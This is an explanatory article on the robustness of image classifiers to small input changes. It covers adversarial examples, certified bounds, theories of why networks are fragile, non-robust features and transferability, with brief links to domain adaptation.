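# Robustness of machine learning predictions to small input changes, and its links to domain adaptation and transfer learning

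## What does it mean for a prediction to be robust?

A machine learning model's predictions are robust to the extent that they stay the same when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after a little blur, so an image classifier should still label it as one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed changes to photographs that were too faint for a person to notice but made an accurate neural network misclassify the images. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

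They started from a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range of 0 to 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. In one set of results for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

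The same paper also compares computed distortions with random noise. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a network with a test error of 1.64% dropped to zero accuracy under computed distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. At a noise level of 1.0, where a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%. The size of a change alone therefore doesn't determine whether it causes errors. The harmful distortions also affected a network they weren't computed for. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves, computed distortions against a network trained on the first half, scaled them up to 0.1, and fed the distorted digits to a network trained on the second half. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

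The networks in this early work were tiny by present standards. People were manipulating classifiers even earlier, with spammers rewording their emails to get past filters well before 2013. Networks remained vulnerable to small input changes as they improved, and theorists are still working out how general this vulnerability is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

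### Scores, margins and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each possible class, which for MNIST are the ten digits 0 to 9. The prediction is the class with the highest score.

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If the digit 3 scores 7.0 and its closest rival, 8, scores 6.5, the margin is 0.5. For the prediction to change, something has to close that gap. (Some papers measure the margin from the score of the true class instead, which makes it negative whenever the model is wrong.)

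How fast the gap can close depends on the gradient. The gradient of a score with respect to the input is a list with one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases. Training a network also uses gradients, but those measure the effect of changing the network's internal weights, which stay fixed here.

### Measuring a change, and choosing one

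Whether an input change counts as small depends on how we measure it. Two measures, both called norms, are common. The first is the largest change to any single input number. The second is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can differ a good deal. If all 784 pixels in an image of a digit shift by 0.01, the largest single change is 0.01 and the Euclidean length is 0.28. Changing just one pixel by 0.28 gives the same Euclidean length, but the largest single change is then 28 times bigger.

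The norm used to measure a change also affects which changes an attacker will find. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that limiting the largest single change tends to produce faint alterations spread over the whole image, whereas limiting Euclidean length gives more localised ones. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it states both the norm and the size limit, which is called the perturbation budget and usually written epsilon. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

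A perturbation, in the sense used from here on, is a change to an input that leaves the correct answer the same. It can come about in several ways:

- A random perturbation comes from a chance process that takes no account of the model, such as adding an independent random number to each pixel.
- A worst-case perturbation is the one that does the model most harm within the budget. If it makes the model err, the altered input is an adversarial example.
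- A natural perturbation, or corruption, arises in ordinary use without an adversary: blur, sensor noise, a typing error.

Random and natural perturbations overlap, since sensor noise is both. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests image classifiers with six mild operations: rotation, brightness, contrast, blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

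A model's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run an attack, which is a search for harmful perturbations, and count the inputs that the model still gets right. A better attack might cause errors on some of those inputs, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

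The term "robust" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region robustness. Prediction-change robustness compares the model's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original input. Corrupted-instance robustness compares the model's answer on the altered input with the correct label of the original input, and error-region robustness compares it with the correct label of the altered input. The last two are equivalent when perturbations don't change the correct label. Prediction-change robustness still differs from them, because a model can give the same wrong answer before and after a perturbation. Kalita and Singh found that many of the wrong predictions made by models trained on a retinal imaging task were also stable.

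### The basic guarantee

The margin and the gradient together give a simple guarantee. Call the margin m. Suppose that the gap between the predicted class and any rival can change by at most L for each unit of distance that the input moves. L is a Lipschitz constant, which is just a ceiling on the steepness of a function. After the input has moved a distance r, each gap has shrunk by at most L × r, so what remains of it is at least

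m − L × r.

This is positive as long as r is less than m/L. Within that distance, no other class can match the predicted class's score, so the prediction cannot change.

If L is 10, the digit with a margin of 0.5 has a safe distance of 0.5/10 = 0.05. A perturbation of length 0.03 can reduce the margin by at most 0.3, which leaves at least 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.06 might reduce the margin by 0.6 and flip the answer, or it might have no effect.

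The argument applies to noise, sensor faults and deliberate attacks alike, because it doesn't depend on the source of the perturbation. The hard part is finding L. For a smooth function, L is the size of the largest gradient in the region of interest, and Hein and Andriushchenko built their guarantee on that fact. They follow the score gap along the straight line from the original input to the altered one, adding up the effect of the gradient at each step. The total cannot exceed the length of the perturbation times the size of the largest gradient along that line. The measure of the gradient's size depends on how the perturbation is measured. If the perturbation is measured by Euclidean length, the gradient is too, but if the budget limits the largest change to any single input entry, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

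They also argue for measuring L only near the input in question. An ideal classifier's output would be almost constant over large regions and change steeply where one class gives way to another. A single L for the whole input space would reflect those steep changes and make every prediction look fragile. A local L can be far smaller, but it supports claims only within the neighbourhood where it was computed. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the local values were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. For a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs, the guarantee is exact, so a perturbation just beyond the safe distance in the worst direction flips the prediction.

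*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a slightly different formula for the safe distance, m/(√2 × L). Here L limits how fast the whole list of scores can change, not the gap between two of them. In the worst case, the leading score falls and its rival rises by the same amount, so the gap closes √2 times as fast as the whole list changes. If the 10 in the example were a bound of this kind, the safe distance would be about 0.035.

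A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within some distance can change a prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses terms from logic to describe certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified prediction is stable but a prediction without a certificate may also be stable.

The gap between the two can be very large. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the steepness of each layer of AlexNet. Because each layer feeds into the next, the bound for the whole network is the product of the layer bounds. The eight they list, which range from 2.75 to 11, multiply to about 790,000. With an L of that size, even a margin of 10 would guarantee stability only within a distance of about 0.00001. This doesn't show that AlexNet is that fragile, because the product assumes that every layer amplifies the perturbation as much as possible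 at the same time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) defines the minimum distortion as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The length of the perturbation found by a successful attack is an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and the distance covered by a certificate is a lower bound.

### Why high confidence guarantees nothing

Most classifiers output a confidence with each prediction. A formula called softmax turns the classifier's scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read the largest as the probability that the prediction is right. Even a prediction made with 99.999% confidence can be overturned by a small change to the input.

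Confidence depends only on the scores at one point, whereas the stability guarantee depends on m/L, where L describes how the scores behave around that point. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten raises its confidence, but the margin m and L both grow tenfold, so the safe distance does not change.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, use a simple two-class classifier to prove that a confident prediction can flip after a small input change. At a chosen input, the first class scores A and the second scores 0. As the input moves a distance t in one particular direction, the first score becomes A − n × t and the second stays at 0. A sets the confidence and n sets the steepness, and the two can be chosen independently. If A is 12 and n is 10,000, the confidence is 99.9994%, yet the answer flips after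 a move of 0.0012. A two-class model with a margin of 0.5 and an L of 10 has a confidence of only 62%, but its prediction is safe over a distance about forty times longer.

That function was invented as an existence proof, but trained networks are by and large no better behaved. Networks trained in the ordinary way are extremely confident. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top-class probability above 0.99999 for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Asante and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset without any defence and measured an accuracy of 83.5% on clean images and 0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already noted that the wrong answers can come with high confidence.

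Confidence is still useful for detecting ordinary mistakes. Kalita and Singh compared it with a consistency score, which measures how well a prediction holds up under their six mild operations. On clean images, confidence was the better guide to which predictions were wrong in every family of models they tried, and it took much less computation. The consistency score was better at distinguishing attacked images from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.83 at an attack budget of 2/255, while confidence reached only 0.37. A result below 0.5 means that the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.

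### From one hospital to another

The input changes discussed so far are small, but many practical failures involve larger changes or a change of task. A medical example helps distinguish the terms. Suppose one hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest scans, and a second hospital wants to use it.

Doctors at either hospital may ask why the model flagged a particular scan. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input, here each pixel or region, influenced the prediction. The explanation is stable if these scores change little when the scan changes slightly, regardless of whether the diagnosis changes.

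The second hospital has different scanners and different patients. This kind of difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is called a domain shift. The first hospital is the source domain and the second is the target domain. The shift need not be small in any norm, and it affects the whole collection of images. It may also change the share of patients who are ill.

Domain adaptation means fitting the model to the target domain. In the unsupervised version, the developers have labelled scans from the first hospital but only unlabelled scans from the second. This is common because hospitals collect scans routinely, but labelling them means paying experts.

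Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task for another. If the second hospital wanted to find rib fractures instead of pneumonia, it could start from the pneumonia model, because much of what that model learned about chest scans should still be useful. Researchers also use "transfer" in a different sense. They say an adversarial example transfers when it fools a network other than the one it was made for, as in the experiment with the two halves of MNIST.

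Fine-tuning is the usual way to do transfer learning. Developers continue training the pretrained weights on data for the new task, often a much smaller set than the original. They may update every weight or only the last few layers.

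## Why can many tiny changes add up to a different answer?

Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can still matter if thousands of them move the score in the same direction. A linear classifier's score, for example, is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, one per pixel of a grey 100 × 100 image, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The score is the gap between the predicted class and its rival, and for one image it is 0.5.

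Now lower every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, and raise every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the sum by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so 10,000 of them reduce it by 1.0. The gap goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the answer flips, although no pixel has moved by as much as three of the 255 brightness steps. Half the change would have been enough to close the gap. (If the signs of the changes were random, most of the pushes would cancel.)

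Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014 as the main cause of adversarial examples. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a budget of epsilon on the largest single change, the score can shift by

epsilon × m × n.

With more inputs, the total shift grows even though the largest single change stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that digital images often discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore ignore changes below that size, but a linear one can't, because it adds up every small contribution.

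### The gradient-sign perturbation

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. Moving each pixel against the sign of its weight is therefore the same as moving it against the sign of the gradient, a method that also applies to nonlinear networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The loss is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, so an attacker wants to raise it. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the entries of the loss gradient, and η₁, η₂ and so on for the changes to the inputs. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by approximately

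g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

If no change may exceed epsilon, each term is largest when the change has size epsilon and the same sign as its gradient entry. The most harmful perturbation, under this straight-line approximation, is therefore

η = epsilon × sign(gradient of the loss).

This became known as the fast gradient sign method. It takes one gradient computation and one step, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimisation for every image.

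For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, the method gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, a quarter of the brightness range. Changes that large are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much smaller budget on GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. A budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the network's label for a photo from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

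Goodfellow and colleagues took the gradient-sign method's success with so little computation as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. Engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear units because these are easier to train. The team also tried a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a particular point. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the gradient-sign method, against 99.9% for a linear classifier, and its confidence was low when it was wrong. But networks of this kind generalise poorly, and deeper versions proved hard to train.

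### Where the linear account falls short

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument leaves out the growth of the score itself. Both the score and the shift that an attacker can cause grow with the number of inputs, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. If the 100 × 100 image in the example had twice the resolution in each direction, the same perturbation would shift the score by 4.0 instead of 1.0, but the gap would be 2.0 instead of 0.5, so the attacker would need the same change per pixel as before.

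They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 50. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

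The worked example is fragile because the positive and negative contributions almost cancel on that image, not because it has many inputs. The gap is only 0.5, while the absolute weights sum to 100. Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem, again with 10,000-pixel images, in which a linear classifier isn't fragile. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and to weigh the pixels on the right about equally. Its answer changes only when the right half is turned past mid-grey, by which point a person would change their answer too.

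One explanation is that the boundary between two classes can tilt. Training images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put a large weight on a pattern that barely varies in the data without losing accuracy, because the pattern almost never affects its answers. An attacker who adds a little of that pattern can then change the score a lot. In experiments with linear classifiers, the strongest adversarial examples came from overfitting, and penalising large weights during training removed them. The same penalty might not work for deep networks, because their boundaries aren't flat.

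The claim that deep networks are nearly linear can also be tested directly. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear in pieces, with a different gradient on each piece. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to locate every piece along a straight line between two inputs. They drew lines from test images to their gradient-sign versions, using networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas each would have stayed on one if the networks were exactly linear. In one set of results, they typically crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as lines of the same length in random directions.

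Crossing many pieces is a problem for the linear account only if the gradient differs much between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by over 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so the more robust networks were more linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which attributes adversarial examples to predictive but fragile features in the data, likewise notes that less linear classifiers haven't turned out to be more robust.

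I think these objections weaken the claim of linearity more than the claim that small effects add up. The effect of a perturbation is still the sum of many small effects, even when the gradient changes along the way. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests, the gradient at the starting point gave a direction that flipped the answers, but it was a poor guide to how much the score would change.

### Networks with random weights

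Tanay and Griffin's objection depends on the score growing as fast as the shift. It does for enlarged digits, because neighbouring pixels repeat each other and the weights match the pattern they form. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the contributions to the score have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum of n contributions typically grows in proportion to √n. The shift from a well-aligned perturbation still grows in proportion to n. The perturbation needed to change the answer, relative to the size of the input, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

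Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that small changes can also flip the prediction of a network with several layers. Each weight in their network is drawn independently from a bell curve, and the sign of its single output gives the predicted class. For any fixed input of d numbers, a single step along the gradient very probably flips that sign. The step's Euclidean length is at most a constant times the input's length divided by √d. When d is 10,000, this limit is the constant times 1% of the input's length.

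The proof shows that, for an input of length √d, the output is very probably no larger than some constant and the gradient no shorter than another. The gradient also barely changes within a fairly large ball around the input. A step of constant length is therefore enough to push the output past zero, and that step is small compared with the input's length.

The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, and even the narrowest layer must be wide compared with a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In the proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so no real network comes close to meeting the condition as written. The constant in the step length also grows exponentially with depth. The result is therefore better read as a statement about how the perturbation scales than as a prediction for a particular network. Bartlett and colleagues also show that depth can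 remove the effect, because a random network gives nearly the same output for every input when the number of layers grows fast enough with the input size.

Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* extends the 1/√d scaling to random convolutional networks. With at least 95% probability, one gradient step of constant length changes the answer. This is essentially the shortest distance possible, since even a single random linear function typically needs a perturbation of that order. The proof assumes a fixed depth, layers that don't widen much, and a smooth activation function, which rules out the ReLU but allows smoothed versions of it.

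Training usually starts from random weights, so these theorems show that a network can be fragile before it has seen any data. Their implications for trained networks are less clear, because an untrained network's answers are arbitrary and training changes the weights to make the answers relate to the images. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour that their proof relies on. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that at least some small trained networks don't.

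### Concentration of measure

Other theorems use the geometry of the input space rather than the network's weights. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, a property called concentration of measure. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, the northern hemisphere plus a strip reaching 0.1 south of the equator covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same hemisphere and strip cover about 99%.

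*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combines this with a classical result that, of all regions covering at least half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when expanded by a fixed distance. If a classifier assigns some class to no more than half the sphere, the remaining region covers at least half, so expanding it by a small distance covers nearly the whole sphere. Almost every point of the class is therefore either already misclassified or a small change away from a different answer. This holds for any shape of boundary and any method of training.

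The theorem does assume that the data are spread out. The guaranteed share of vulnerable points is

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1) × epsilon²/2),

where n is the number of dimensions and V is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. If the images of a class crowd into a tiny part of the space, V is enormous and the guarantee disappears. The theorem also counts any nearby point with a different output, including points where the correct answer has changed as well.

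Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube rather than a sphere. The result is much weaker when the budget limits the largest change to any one pixel value. At the common budget of 8/255, their simplest formula gives a negative probability, so it guarantees nothing, though a sharper version can help when a class takes up a very small part of the cube. They also describe a class of images for which robustness has no fundamental link to dimension, and they conclude that the data distribution is the primary cause of vulnerability.

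In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data spread evenly over two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point is on, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points along the surface of their own sphere, so that the correct answer couldn't change, still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

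Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a typical point can be from the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, if a model is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere, that distance is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million raises the limit only to about 0.23. The limit doesn't apply to a model with no errors, and they trained one, using a network that squares its hidden values, which suits the problem. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. When trained on only a million points, it also made no errors in 20 million tests, but it did have adversarial examples.

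Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Because real data may lie near a much thinner, structured surface, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats such results as a warning about geometry rather than proof that robustness on real images is impossible. Human vision also gives reason to doubt that geometry alone makes every classifier fragile. If it did, people should have errors close to almost every image, since a person sorting images is also a classifier in the sense of these theorems. But the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out. People may have some undetected errors of this kind, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system to search for them, but there is little sign of a problem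 as severe as the one in networks.

### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is the cause, but they mean the dimension of the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class, and it contains every input to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. The number of pixels is fixed and natural images occupy few dimensions, but training can change this set because it depends on the network.

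To sample the set for "cat", they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the network's probability for "cat", keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9 and start again from new noise. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the samples' variances along their main directions, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions and not at all in the third. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, since these tend to be almost equal in high dimensions. With a limited number of samples, this second measure gives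 only a lower bound on the dimension.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. For a standard network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%, the participation ratio was about 3,060, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural images in each class, the two measures gave about 10 and 20. The gap was wider for a standard ImageNet network, with over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, and the dimension was as high for a line of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

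It is hard to be far from a set that extends in nearly every direction. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid. Each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every dimension. That is still much too far for a normal attack, because changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid therefore shows why the distance shrinks, but not why it shrinks enough for such attacks to succeed.

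They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that were farther from random images. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the value of 10 for natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

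This correlation fits the hypothesis, but it can't show that high dimension causes fragility. Training against attacks might raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension without one causing the other. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become fairly robust with hardly any reduction in dimension for some classes.

The sampling method also ties the measured dimension to the network's fragility. If a slight change to random noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples stay close to their starting points and keep the noise's full dimension. A high measured dimension may then be partly a result of the fragility it is supposed to explain. The 0.9 confidence threshold further complicates the comparison. The robust networks typically gave only 60% to 70% confidence to real images they classified correctly,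 while standard networks often gave 95% or more, so the robust networks' samples had to reach a confidence well above what those networks typically give to real photographs.

The comparison of the 18 networks can't settle the question, because their developers weren't trying to lower the dimension. A more direct test would be to lower it by some means other than training against attacks and see whether robust accuracy rises.

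## Does the fragility come from the features a model learns?

Fragility may also come from what a network learns from its data, which explanations based on linearity, random weights and high dimension mostly leave out. Some patterns in photographs predict the label well but are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for relying on these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them to change its prediction.

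*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, makes the idea precise for two classes labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average over the data, which means that it correlates with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs every input, within the budget, to make the product as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary data but loses its correlation with the label under attack.

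### An accurate rule that small changes defeat

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data for which any highly accurate rule must be fragile. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label.

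Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label. The sign of any one of them matches the label only about 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label for 97.7% of inputs, more often than the strong feature's does.

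An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.04 against the label shifts their average to two standard deviations on the wrong side. The accuracy of a rule that uses only the average falls to 2.3%, although no feature has moved by more than 4% of its standard deviation. The small changes add up, as they do in any linear classifier. The strong feature would have to move by 1 before its sign became unclear, so a rule that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The most accurate rule on clean inputs combines the strong feature with the average. It gets 99.2% of clean inputs right, but only 9.8% of attacked ones.

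Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer rule can escape this. If a classifier errs on at most a share δ of clean inputs, its robust accuracy is at most

(0.95/0.05) × δ = 19 × δ,

so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they do in the other class, while the strong feature usually still matches the true label. Clean inputs from the other class show the same combination 5% of the time, and an accurate classifier has to assign them to that class. The attack makes the combination appear 95% of the time. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

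*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs aren't proper adversarial examples under its definition. With the weak features changed, the other class is usually the more probable label. The classifier has then failed only if the original label still counts as correct.

Photographs may also differ from the construction, in which the two classes overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that images from different classes are rarely close together in standard test sets, and concludes that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification. A network can still end up fragile when a robust and accurate rule exists. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training picks an accurate but fragile boundary and only robust training finds the perfect one. How much robust training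 reduces accuracy in practice is a separate question.

### Training on features that people can't see

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help. They used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. They perturbed each training image until that network assigned it to a chosen target class. The perturbation's Euclidean length was at most 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness steps per colour value if spread evenly.
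3. They relabelled the image with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on the original test set, with unaltered images and correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

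A stricter version of the experiment always used the next class in the dataset's list as the label, so cats became "deer" and dogs became "frogs". A network that learned from the visible animals would call every cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, and its answers matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of the test images, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the animals.

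As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a network trained on worst-case perturbed inputs (adversarial training). Small perturbations hardly change such a network's predictions, so they should add few predictive patterns to the images. The new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

Their other experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps until it produced activations similar to the original's in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. This image should keep the original's features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random starting image has no systematic relation to the label. They then trained a new network on these images in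 the ordinary way, and made a control set using a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

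Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget, still well short of adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues checked the result with attacks of up to 2,500 steps, and accuracy fell by no more than 2%. However, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 NeurIPS paper that found networks trained on "robust features" were still highly fragile under stronger attacks.

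The patterns in the relabelled set helped with new test images, which overfitted patterns wouldn't do. This is evidence against Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes the large weights that tilt a classifier's boundary.

The most accurate classifier can give a large weight to a faint pattern. If features are independent and normally distributed, with opposite means and equal variances in the two classes, the most accurate rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose a strong pattern averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a faint one averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250. The faint pattern gets the larger weight because it separates the classes better, but a change of about 0.12 in it flips the answer on an average input. Ilyas and colleagues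 proved that robust training in a model of this kind acts as if the variances were larger, which reduces the weight on faint patterns the most.

### Why one adversarial example fools several models

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that distortions made for one digit classifier also fooled another trained on different images of digits. Non-robust features can explain this because they belong to the data, so separately trained networks can learn the same ones. The result would be harder to explain if each network's fragility came from its own accidental flaws. In the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, every highly accurate classifier relies on the weak features, so an attacker who shifts all of those features can fool any such classifier without having seen it.

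Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five network designs. They trained each on the next-class images, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on the original test set. The designs with the highest accuracy were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. Five designs are a small sample, but a critic's experiment also supported the link.

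Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, changes an image in small steps towards the wrong class and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds a set limit. Nakkiran added the goal of keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. With no pixel value changed by more than 8/255, his examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network predict the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary attacks, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%.

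He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. Networks trained on the ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of the original test images correctly, and those trained on his classified 2.5% correctly. So the perturbations that didn't transfer also didn't teach a new network the true classes. In the original team's reply to its critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues say that this result falls on the trend line from the five designs.

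Besides removing the target class's features, though, Nakkiran's second goal may have made the shifted labels easier for a new network to learn, because it rewards changes that make the true class more obvious to the other ten networks. His ordinary perturbations also gave a less striking result than the original experiment. The new network matched the shifted labels on 40.4% of test images and the true labels on 23.7%, so it relied more on the visible animals in this set-up. The preference for non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and the network.

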